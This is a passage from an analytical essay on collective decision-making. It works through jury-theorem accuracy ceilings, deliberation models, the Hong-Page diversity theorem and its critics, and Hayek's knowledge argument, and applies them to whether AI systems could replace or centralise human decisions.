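The same reasoning gives the highest accuracy that a crowd can reach when its members share their evidence. Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, and each voter is right with probability 0.7 when it does not mislead and 0.3 when it does. A single voter is right with probability

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Now let Q be the probability that a majority of some given size is right when the evidence is good. By the symmetry, the majority is right with probability 1 − Q when the evidence is misleading. Its overall reliability is

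0.9 × Q + 0.1 × (1 − Q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × Q

Since Q cannot exceed 1, no crowd can be right more than 90% of the time. Eleven voters reach about 84%, and 101 voters are so close to 90% that adding more makes no practical difference. Someone who knew only that each voter was right 66% of the time, and who assumed independence, would expect 101 voters to be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The actual error rate is about 10%, at least a hundred times as high.

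In general, the ceiling is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither. A group can raise it only by getting better evidence or by drawing on sources that do not fail together. If the same huge electorate split evenly between three independent news sources, each misleading 10% of the time, the majority would go wrong only when at least two sources misled their readers, so the ceiling would rise from 90% to 97.2%.

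Even an unlimited supply of new evidence might not remove the ceiling altogether. The Stanford entry describes doctors who each run their own test on a patient. Each additional doctor contributes new information rather than another reading of the same result, which is much closer to what Condorcet assumed. But something unusual about the patient's body might still make all the tests fail together. Most political decisions also offer less scope for new tests. A country about to adopt a new constitution, for example, has limited relevant history to study, however many citizens study it.

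### What deliberation changes

Condorcet's version of the theorem makes discussion before a vote look useless or harmful. Independent voters in a large enough group will find the right answer without talking, and talking gives them common reasons for error. Dietrich and Spiekermann's revision makes discussion more attractive. It holds the circumstances of each case fixed, including any evidence the voters share. Sharing evidence therefore need not break independence within each case, and it may well raise competence.

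Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model deliberation using a fixed set of sources, each of which gives a noisy signal about the right option. Each person knows only some of the sources, and during deliberation people share some of what they know and absorb some of what others share. With five sources and moderate noise, a person who knew all five would be right 86.8% of the time, and no group can do better on average, whether or not it deliberates.

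Deliberation can help a group get close to that limit. Without it, the model's guarantee for very large groups requires each person to have more than an 87% chance of knowing any given source. Above that level, more than half the people know all five sources (0.87⁵ is about one half), so a fully informed majority decides. If people deliberate, they can start with only a 20% chance of knowing each source, provided that they have an 85% chance of absorbing whatever others share and that new members keep contributing.

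Deliberation helps by correcting three defects of a simple vote. A vote can give too much weight to widely known evidence, because that evidence influences many ballots. It gives the same weight to someone with strong evidence and someone with weak evidence. It also misses conclusions that require combining two pieces of information held by different people. In simulations with nine people, deliberation usually helped, but it did harm in some cases where people had little evidence in common, where they told each other very little but absorbed almost everything they heard, or where some evidence was much easier to share or absorb than the rest. In all the harmful cases, a few pieces of evidence came to dominate the vote. For example, if one misleading report is the only thing anyone mentions, it can overturn a correct majority even though the group's evidence as a whole supports the right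 answer. The paper recommends that everyone contribute substantially and that no piece of evidence be privileged.

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, study what happens when people speak only to correct the majority. In their example, there are five pieces of evidence for the better option and four for the worse one, and each of three people knows three pieces. Two of the people favour the better option. The third disagrees and reveals evidence for the worse option, and the other two change their minds. All three now favour the worse option, so nobody has a reason to reveal the remaining evidence and the discussion ends.

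Their jury theorem shows when a large group recovers from this. The results below come from applying their formulas to a case with 60 pieces of evidence for the better option and 40 for the worse one. Everyone starts with an odd number of randomly drawn pieces, so no one begins undecided.

| Pieces each person knows | First vote | After the first dissenters speak | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
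| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 to 79 | Right | Right | Right |
| 81 or more | Right | No dissent | Right |

In a very large group, the dissenters collectively know all 40 pieces of evidence for the worse option. When they reveal them, a person who began with 39 pieces or fewer cannot possibly know enough on the other side to resist. Someone who began with 41 or more might. Those few who hold out become the new dissenters, reveal all 60 pieces of evidence for the better option, and win everybody back. (The formulas don't settle what happens at 65 and 67.)

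Bauer and Haret think the range in which deliberation fails may be the more realistic one, because people seldom examine so much of the evidence before forming an opinion. In simulations where people knew less, making evidence for the better option somewhat harder to find could improve the result, because its supporters then started in the minority and had a reason to speak. The failure depends heavily on the rule that the majority stays silent, and in this model a chair who asked both sides for all their evidence would prevent it. The model also assumes that every piece of evidence counts equally and that nobody rejects or conceals evidence for strategic reasons, so it is better evidence about the order in which people should speak than about how often real discussions go wrong.

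### Large electorates and panels of experts

The revised theorem gives an argument against leaving a decision to one person. In the ceiling example, replacing a single ruler with 101 people of the same competence raises the rate of correct decisions from 66% to 90%. But replacing those 101 people with 10 million raises the rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The argument from numbers therefore supports moving from a ruler to an assembly much more strongly than moving from an assembly to a referendum.

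As Steingrüber and Baum noted, epistocrats can use the theorem too. Suppose a large panel of experts understands the evidence better than the public does, and is misled in 5% of cases rather than 10%. The panel's chance of being right can then approach 95%, while the public's cannot exceed 90%, however many people vote. If the experts all trained in one tradition and made the same mistakes, while citizens drew on three independent sources that each misled them in 10% of cases, the public could overtake the panel and approach 97.2%. But a panel could also recruit from three traditions. If each independently misled its members in 5% of cases, a panel of a few hundred could come very close to its ceiling of about 99.3%. The jury theorem would therefore favour the whole electorate over such a panel only if ordinary citizens contributed evidence that a more carefully chosen panel could not.

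## Testing the cognitive-diversity argument

Ordinary citizens might add cognitive diversity to a well-chosen panel. The mathematical case for its value rests on two results that people often confuse, one about averaging guesses at a number and the other about searching for a better solution. In *Making the Difference*, Page treats prediction and problem solving separately, and claims that people who solve problems together can achieve more than the sum of what their tools would achieve separately.

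### Averaging guesses

The diversity prediction theorem applies when several people guess a number and the group adopts the mean of their guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the guesses differ from it by 25, 5 and 20, so their variance is (625 + 25 + 400)/3 = 350. The crowd's squared error is therefore 375 − 350 = 25, which matches the direct calculation, (105 − 100)² = 25.

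The theorem follows from algebra alone, with no assumptions about the people. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the gap between that person's guess and the mean. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because the gaps add up to zero, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the crowd can do worse than its best member. If the guess of 80 had been 120, each person would have missed by as much as before, but all three guesses would have been too high. The variance would have fallen to about 39 and the crowd's squared error would have risen to about 336, while the person who guessed 110 would still have had a squared error of 100.

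More variety can also make the crowd less accurate. If the guess of 80 had been 20, the variance would rise from 350 to 2,150, but the average individual squared error would rise to 2,375 and the crowd's squared error to 225. Variety helps only if individual accuracy doesn't fall too much. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, describes the roles of ability and diversity as asymmetric. Perfect individuals guarantee a perfect crowd, but no amount of variance guarantees one. The theorem applies to forecasts, such as how many patients a clinic will treat, but not to thinking of a better site.

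### Searching in turn

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied how people or programs search for solutions. They describe each solver by a perspective, which is a way of representing the possible solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing what to try next.

In their computer experiment, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. All the searchers see the ring in the same way, but each has a different heuristic, a list of three step lengths in a fixed order. A searcher with the list (1, 4, 11) looks 1 point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. She then does the same with 4 points, then 11, then 1 again, always from her current point, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Her score is the average value of her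 stopping points over all possible starting points.

Group members search in turn. The first improves the solution as far as she can, the next starts from there, and they keep going round until nobody can improve it further. Hong and Page compared teams of the highest-scoring individuals with randomly drawn teams of the same size. The table gives the averages over 50 trials.

| Team size | Longest possible step | Score of the best individuals as a team | Score of the random team |
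|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams won in all three settings, but the individual searchers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run with steps of up to 12 points, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones averaged 85.6, a difference of only 1.5 points. These wins are therefore weak evidence about contests between searchers whose abilities are far apart.

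The random teams won because they checked more points before stopping. A team stops only at a point that is higher than every point its members can step to. High scorers tend to share step lengths, so a team of them checks fewer points. Doubling the random team from 10 to 20 members barely helped when steps went up to 12, because ten random lists already include nearly all 12 step lengths.

### The theorem on a ring of six points

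Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was meant to explain the experiment. It concerns a finite set of solutions, one of which is the best, and searchers who all value the solutions in the same way. The assumptions are:

1. A searcher never ends at a worse solution than she started from, and a second search from her own stopping point gets her no further.
2. No searcher reaches the best solution from every starting point ("difficulty").
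3. For every solution except the best, at least one searcher would move away from it ("diversity").
4. One searcher has a higher average score than all the others.
5. A team stops only where every member is stuck.
6. Each draw for a team is independent, every kind of searcher has some chance of turning up, and the same kind can turn up repeatedly.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ < N such that N₁ searchers drawn at random outperform the best N₁ from a separate draw of N searchers.

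We can check this by hand on a ring of six points. Ann looks one point clockwise, moves there if its value is higher, and repeats. Ben does the same but looks two points clockwise.

| Starting point | Value | Ann stops at | Ben stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 (value 50) | 1 (value 30) |
| 2 | 50 | 2 (value 50) | 6 (value 100) |
| 3 | 20 | 4 (value 70) | 5 (value 40) |
| 4 | 70 | 4 (value 70) | 6 (value 100) |
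| 5 | 40 | 6 (value 100) | 5 (value 40) |
| 6 | 100 | 6 (value 100) | 6 (value 100) |

Ann averages 73.3 and Ben 68.3, so Ann is the better searcher. Each of them sometimes gets stuck before reaching point 6, but at every other point at least one of them can make progress. From point 1, for example, Ann moves to point 2 and gets stuck, and then Ben moves to point 4 and on to point 6. Together they reach point 6 from every starting point and score 100.

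Now suppose there are unlimited copies of Ann and Ben. A large enough random team will contain at least one of each and score 100. To form the best team of the same size, we draw a much larger pool and keep the highest scorers. These are all copies of Ann, who get stuck in the same places, so the team scores 73.3, no better than Ann alone. Without copies, the two best people would be Ann and Ben, and there would be no conflict between ability and diversity.

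### Landemore's step to democracy

Landemore, whom Romaniega quotes at length, takes from Hong and Page the claim that cognitive diversity matters more to a group's problem-solving than its members' individual competence does. She adds that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can select in advance the people whose ways of thinking will be useful. Including everybody on equal terms, she argues, gives the best chance of having the right mixture. In her model of democracy, citizens deliberate inclusively and then decide by majority rule. She concludes that real democracies should become much more inclusive, for instance by replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

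The premise about unpredictability is good. Ben is the weaker searcher on the ring, so a test of individual ability would have excluded him, but Ann needs him to get past point 2.

The rest of the argument is harder to accept. Nobody votes in Hong and Page's model. When any searcher finds an improvement, the whole team moves, because everyone can see that it is better. The model therefore supports letting everyone propose solutions much more directly than it supports letting everyone decide. A ruler who collected suggestions from the public and adopted the best ones would get the same benefit. The model also gives no reason to keep adding people once a group contains all the useful approaches, so it fits the random assemblies Landemore favours better than a referendum of millions.

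The model also assumes that everyone values the solutions in the same way, so it leaves out the conflicts over values that Fuerstein also found missing from Landemore's mugging example. Even people with the same aim may not recognise a better answer. *The more the merrier?* (2018) concludes that large groups may be the wrong choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that one answer is better than another. Hong and Page themselves warn that people from different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust when they work together, which could cancel the advantage of thinking differently.

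### Thompson's objection and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. In her counterexample, two mediocre solutions have equal value. One searcher moves from the first to the second, and another moves back. This satisfies the diversity assumption, but neither move gains anything, and the team can go back and forth without reaching the best solution. We can repair the theorem by requiring every solution to have a different value.

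Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. She imagines six kinds of searcher, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six faces, so a random team of fifty contains every kind of searcher and, by assumption, always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best searcher at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one searcher who, by assumption, sometimes fails. It is unsurprising that all six kinds together do better than one of them alone. An employer can't use the theorem to decide whether to hire the 20 best applicants or 20 random ones, although Hong and Page introduced their paper with that question.

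Hong and Page anticipated part of this. They say the top performers are identical only in the simplified version they presented, which has finitely many solutions, and are merely similar in the general version. Romaniega denies that this rescues the theorem. He also points out that, under its assumptions, a large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously. Anyone who doubts that a real assembly would do this has reason to doubt that the assumptions apply to it.

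Another odd consequence of these assumptions is that extra copies of a problem-solver add nothing. Romaniega says that 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do no better on a very hard mathematical problem than one Tao. Real copies could divide the work. This matters for AI because developers can copy a system. The AI company Anthropic reports that simple swarms of AI agents are already useful for problems that split into many independent parts, such as finding vulnerabilities in software.

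Romaniega then proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. He allows members of a group to undo one another's suggestions, so discussion can end in deadlock. Under these assumptions, a less varied group whose members never make a solution worse outperforms a group with the full range of approaches but slightly less ability. Romaniega offers the theorem to show how much the result depends on the choice of assumptions, and he claims no social significance for it.

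Thompson also reran the computer experiment and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she credits the random teams' success to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. Teams she built to have the highest possible diversity rating did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Romaniega cites replies by Kuehn in 2017 and Singer in 2019, and notes that Thompson's critics have focused on this part of her argument.

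Her argument is weaker here, because the diversity rating is a poor measure of how differently people search. It counts the positions in which two lists differ, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, even though searchers with these lists get stuck at the same points. Ten searchers could get the highest rating with only ten different step lengths among them. The number of different step lengths better explains which team wins. In the lists that Thompson printed from her own run, where steps went up to 20, the ten best searchers use only 10 different step lengths and a sample team of ten random searchers uses 19. Drawing searchers at random produced variety, which kept the team from stopping too early. So the theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions, but the experiment shows a real effect under its own conditions.

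### When ability wins

Those conditions are unusual. Neighbouring points on Hong and Page's ring have unrelated values, so a searcher who does well on one ring has little advantage on the next. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* argues that this makes it misleading to call high scorers on a random ring able or expert. Expertise makes more sense on a smoother ring, where nearby points have similar values and skill carries over to other rings. With the other settings unchanged, teams of the best performers beat diverse teams on smoother rings, though a larger pool of heuristics can restore the diverse teams' advantage. In *Diversität und Demokratie*, Berger, Singer and colleagues also deny that the best performers in the original model are experts. They found that diversity lost its advantage in a related model where the best performers resemble experts more closely.

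*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) repeats Hong and Page's simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. Research on actual tasks is a better guide. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier work and reports that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate quantities, but ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. That favours engineers for designing a dam, but not necessarily for estimating how many people will use its electricity.

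Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, gives a condition for voting rather than searching. His groups are more diverse if their members are less likely to copy an opinion leader, which has more to do with independence than with different ways of thinking. Let π be the probability that a voter copies the leader, and let Δp be the margin by which voters who judge for themselves are more likely to approve the right option than a wrong one. Starting from the same π and Δp, suppose one group becomes more competent by λ and another becomes less likely to copy by ε. The more diverse group does better if

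ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp)

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the leader backs a wrong option. The right option has a lead of Δp among the voters who judge for themselves but loses all the votes of the share π who copy the leader, so its expected lead is Δp(1 − π) − π. In one of Karge's examples, π is 0.2 and Δp is 0.5, which gives a lead of 0.2. Raising competence by 0.1, so that Δp is 0.6, increases the lead to 0.28. Reducing the share of copiers by about 0.053, from 20% to just under 15%, has the same effect.

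This is a clear advantage for diversity, but it concerns the minimum chance of success that Karge can guarantee, and the actual chance may be higher. The advantage also holds only against leaders who mislead. If the leader is almost always right, refusing to copy it prevents few mistakes, and the more competent group may well do better in practice.

### Adding a superintelligence

The theorem depends on the difficulty assumption, that no single searcher always finds the best solution. If a superintelligence always did, the theorem would not apply. On the ring of six points, a searcher who inspected every point would score 100, and neither Ann nor Ben could improve on that. Thompson likewise observes that on the ring of 2,000 points, an algorithm that checks every point beats every team in the experiment.

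For most real problems, even a superintelligence could not check every option. A law with 300 independent yes-or-no provisions has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI would have to understand the problem well enough to ignore nearly all of them. It might do this reliably when designing a dam but not when drafting a constitution, so the difficulty assumption could be false for some decisions and true for others.

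Suppose the AI nearly always succeeds. On the small ring, it reaches point 6 from everywhere except point 4, where it gets stuck at a value of 70, so it averages 95. Ann can't help, because the next point is worth only 40. Ben, the weaker human, can step from point 4 to point 6, which raises the average to 100. This supports Landemore's claim that the most useful partner need not be the most able. But people can now add at most 5 to the average, and only if somebody like Ben is available and the AI uses his suggestion.

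The AI could get this benefit without giving Ben any power. If it values the solutions as he does, it can check his suggestion and adopt it. Giving people the final decision would bring back the risk that they reject good advice. The model excludes that risk by assuming that no searcher ever makes a solution worse. Human votes would be useful if the AI valued the wrong things or refused good suggestions, but the benefit would come from restraining the AI rather than from cognitive diversity.

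People can't necessarily help with a problem that is too hard even for a superintelligence, though defenders of broad choice might expect them to matter most there. The theorem also requires that somebody else can make progress from the point where the AI is stuck. An AI on the ring of 2,000 points that can take steps of every length from 1 to 20 will usually fail to find the highest point. As Thompson points out, the second-highest point traps every searcher unless the highest one lies within the next 20 points. Yet none of the 6,840 searchers in Hong and Page's largest pool could help the AI, because it has already tried all their steps. A searcher who could jump 21 points might help, however poor her own score.

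The argument therefore depends on whether people can make moves that the AI cannot, and a high AI failure rate doesn't show that they can. A superintelligence could outdo the best humans and still lack some human ways of approaching a problem, so it might have blind spots that a nurse or a novelist doesn't share. Such blind spots become less likely as it gets better at learning and imitating human methods.

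### Diversity without people

The theorem doesn't require the searchers to be human, and in the experiment they were very short computer programs. If a varied team beats a single excellent searcher, a government could consult several AIs with different designs, training and instructions. People would improve the search only if they had useful approaches that no available AI had.

Making the AIs different enough may be difficult. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLMs* finds that when AI agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, work in groups, their outputs become nearly identical over time, even when the agents have different architectures and start from different prompts. The paper attributes this to the shared context, the shared task description and the feedback agents give one another. It recommends having the agents reason separately part of the time,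 which would be sensible for a human committee too. Separation can't remove every similarity, since AI models may share errors before they communicate.

People could then be a useful source of variety, as long as using the same AI tools hasn't made them all think alike. A sensible team for a hard problem might include several separately developed AIs and a large public free to suggest improvements. Some of the best suggestions may not need an unusual heuristic. For example, a resident who has watched a proposed clinic site flood every winter can improve the plan by pointing that out.

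## Finding out who holds the relevant knowledge

A resident who has lived beside a clinic site and knows that it floods may choose better than a far cleverer planner who has never heard of the floods, even if she is not good at solving problems. Defenders of broad choice generalise from such cases. They argue that facts about local circumstances, skills and wants are dispersed among millions of people, so those people should make the decisions that depend on these facts. An AI that could collect the facts would undermine this conclusion, because it could then decide without the people.

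### Hayek's argument

The argument comes from a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources sensibly. Factories and machines would have no market prices if nobody privately owned them, he reasoned, so planners could not compare the costs of different ways of making things. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a central planner with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Lange accepted that planners need prices but thought a planning board could set them. As *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) explains, the board would set prices by trial and error, revising one whenever a surplus or shortage appeared.

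Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the planners had misunderstood the problem. Knowledge of resources, techniques and preferences exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, held by separate people. If one person knew all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be pure logic. Every economy involves planning, so the dispute is about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves. The answer depends mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know.

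Hayek concedes that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. But he says that "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" also matters. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Planners could ask for statistics, but statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also keep changing. Total output looks steady only because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He concludes that the "man on the spot" should decide.

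This person still knows very little about the rest of the economy, but prices supply the information he lacks. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers who don't know why it rose still use less tin or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer and its price rises, so its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarcer.

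Two of Hayek's concessions matter when the comparison includes AI. He grants that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market. He also writes that society can use a person's special knowledge only if the decisions are left to him "or are made with his active coöperation". The cooperation clause leaves room for a planner who consults people properly.

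Lange's planning board has to notice a shortage before it can change a price, and it has to do this for every grade of every good in every place. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later suggested that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in less than half a second. That would answer the objection that the arithmetic is too slow, but not Hayek's objection that nobody has the numbers to put into the equations. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), therefore see modern proposals for computerised planning as Lange and Lerner's model repackaged. They may be too quick to equate the two, because AI could help to collect the numbers as well as process them. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks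 the debate has reopened because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle.

### Four claims about knowledge

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes to Hayek the view that socially relevant knowledge is dispersed, is tied to particular circumstances, and often changes too quickly for anyone to centralise it in time. An AI might overcome one of these difficulties without overcoming the others.

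Dispersion by itself is the least serious problem. If five thousand shopkeepers each know how many tins of soup they have in stock, each can report the number.

Much knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made this idea famous with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues for a central office.

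A third difficulty is delay. A fishmonger can report exactly what is on his counter, but if the report takes a day to reach the planners, they will be planning for fish he has already sold or thrown away.

Finally, some knowledge may exist only because people are making choices. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of survey data would have revealed the demand, since people wanted the Walkman partly because it existed. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* likewise holds that market bargaining generates knowledge that cannot otherwise exist. This fourth claim is much less prominent in Hayek's 1945 article than the others. In his main example, tin is already scarce, and its price conveys that scarcity.

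People who have knowledge and can express it may still have reasons to lie. A factory manager who expects planners to turn his answer into a quota will understate what the factory can produce. Villages competing for a clinic will exaggerate how many of their people are ill. Hayek saw that a society needs "inducements" as well as information, and prices provide some. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok call a price "a signal wrapped up in an incentive", a phrase quoted in Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*. A manufacturer who exaggerates his need for tin, for example, has to pay for the extra tin.

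A planner can sometimes create a similar incentive. Suppose two factories bid for a machine that is worth 70 to the first and 50 to the second, and the higher bidder gets it but pays the lower bid. The first factory pays 50 whether it bids 70 or 60, so it gains nothing by understating, and if it bids below 50 it loses a machine it wanted. The best strategy for both factories is to bid what the machine is worth to them. But no such procedure works for every kind of decision. An AI that measured things directly would not remove the problem either, because people who know what it measures can change their behaviour to influence the result.

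### A model of cafés and headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI might change the balance. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as two café managers and the company that franchises their cafés. They first agree who will own the cafés. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds.

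The division uses the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds when the three arrive in a random order. The managers cannot cooperate with each other unless headquarters is present. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. In one, he arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two, he arrives last. These cases therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

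Let v be the value that a little more effort by a manager adds when he works with headquarters and one café. Two numbers then describe the business. The coordination multiplier λ is at least 1, and it measures how much more the same effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α lies between 0 and 1, and it measures how much of v a manager can achieve alone with his own café. The full group has both cafés whoever owns them, so we can ignore that case. The rest of the manager's reward for extra effort is

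λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns his own café

A manager without a café earns nothing by working alone, so the first line has only one term. The first reward is larger if λ > 1 + 3α, and headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore produces a larger total surplus under the same condition (Proposition 1). With α at 0.2, any λ above 1.6 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might also do better at a lower λ if the extra investment by headquarters is valuable enough.

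Proposition 2 adds Hayek's assumption. Each café now needs its manager's local knowledge, which he cannot transfer. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, it can use only one café, so the coordination multiplier disappears from the first line. The manager's reward is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, and headquarters has the same incentives under both. As long as a manager can achieve anything alone, local ownership is better, however large λ is.

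AI changes this result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI systems that read old archives, learn know-how from recordings of skilled workers, and find patterns that no person could. A local shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now work from detailed sales records. If the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the café, Proposition 1 applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek's sentence about leaving decisions to the person with the knowledge, but stop before his alternative of deciding with that person's cooperation. The omission makes the choice between moving the knowledge and delegating the decision look starker than it is in Hayek.

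Knowledge that can move may still overwhelm the people who receive it. Proposition 3 therefore considers N identical managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their units. Central ownership yields a larger surplus if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and K = 2, this reduces to 1 + 3α. With 100 units, the thresholds are:

| Units headquarters can process | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
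|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.04 | 18.16 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 3.63 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.82 |

When headquarters can process only 10 units, the gains from coordinating those 10 have to outweigh the stronger incentives that local ownership would give to all 100 managers. With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make a manager's effort about 12 times as productive, which is implausible for a café. If AI lets headquarters process all 100 units, coordination only has to raise that productivity by just over 20%, so better processing alone can make central control reasonable.

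We can be less confident in the exact thresholds than in their direction. Nobody has measured λ or α here. The surplus is what the managers and headquarters share, which may differ from what is good for customers or anyone else. The extension to N managers also favours central ownership, because it treats every partial group that includes headquarters as if it contained only one manager. With 100 managers, most such groups would contain many, and headquarters could help them coordinate even if the managers owned their cafés.

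### The early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of centralisation well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that managers were there to execute the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about a half to a third. The four largest retailers' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other research finds that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

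The two companies fit the model well, because at both, information moved to headquarters and decision-making then moved there too. The figures on market share are weaker evidence. A retailer can buy up its competitors and still let every shop manager choose the stock, and chains may have grown for other reasons, such as lower prices from suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that these trends may not predict the effects of much stronger AI. They also mention an early experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop failed to make a profit.

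Simulations have not yet settled the question either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares a planner with a market, but the planner has direct access to production data, while the market agents do not use the same technological network. The paper acknowledges that the two sides do not face the same discovery problem. Hayek made a similar complaint about economists, arguing that to assume one mind already has all the facts is to "assume the problem away".

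### When decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that some knowledge may be hard to transfer. People still fold laundry more reliably than machines do, and they often read faces better. They can learn from a few examples and sometimes do better with rare cases, such as an unusual disease on an X-ray. Idiosyncratic tastes are also hard to predict because there is little data about them. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these advantages will probably shrink as AI improves. A comparison between people and a superintelligence has to leave most of them out.

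A second group of good reasons to spread decisions over many places would hold even if machines made every decision. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to steer itself. Local control is also useful when conditions change quickly or when nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen. But the decider in each place could be a machine, so anyone defending human choice needs a further argument.

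Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's third concession is that people may want human judges, pilots or therapists, and that laws may require them. On the outcome-centred reading, a strong enough preference for human deciders can make human decisions better for the people affected. But this preference reflects what people value, and it does not show that human deciders know more.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. A franchise's headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already prescribes many local decisions. With an AI that could forecast demand and manage stock, a restaurant owner might not need headquarters. Goldfarb cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

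In the model, this would raise α. If managers could achieve 80% of v alone rather than 20%, the threshold for λ with full processing capacity would rise from 1.20 to 1.82. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that transfers in this direction are possible but think that central control will still prevail where coordination matters a great deal. The same technology can therefore favour central or local control, depending largely on who has access to it. Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet. He also warns that decentralisation carries risks, because tools that help a restaurant owner may also help somebody planning a cyberattack.

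Daron Acemoglu, another economist, worries more about who controls the centre. In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, he argued that when about five million Ukrainians starved in the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so better knowledge would not have saved them. This is a strong objection to treating planning as a purely technical problem, but it concerns the planner's aims. Whether people could trust a central AI with so much knowledge is a separate question. Acemoglu also feared that a large share of humanity might come to rely on the same AI model for information. A million people could then each make their own decisions and still make the same errors, like voters who all rely on the same broadcast.

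Some economists think AI will make the economy harder to plan. In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), Tabarrok expects millions of AI agents to buy and sell on behalf of people and firms. An AI planner would have to predict all the others, so greater computing power would improve the planner but also make its task more complex. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that the way developers build AI agents can make them behave differently from what economic theory predicts, so existing models of human buyers and sellers may be a poor guide.

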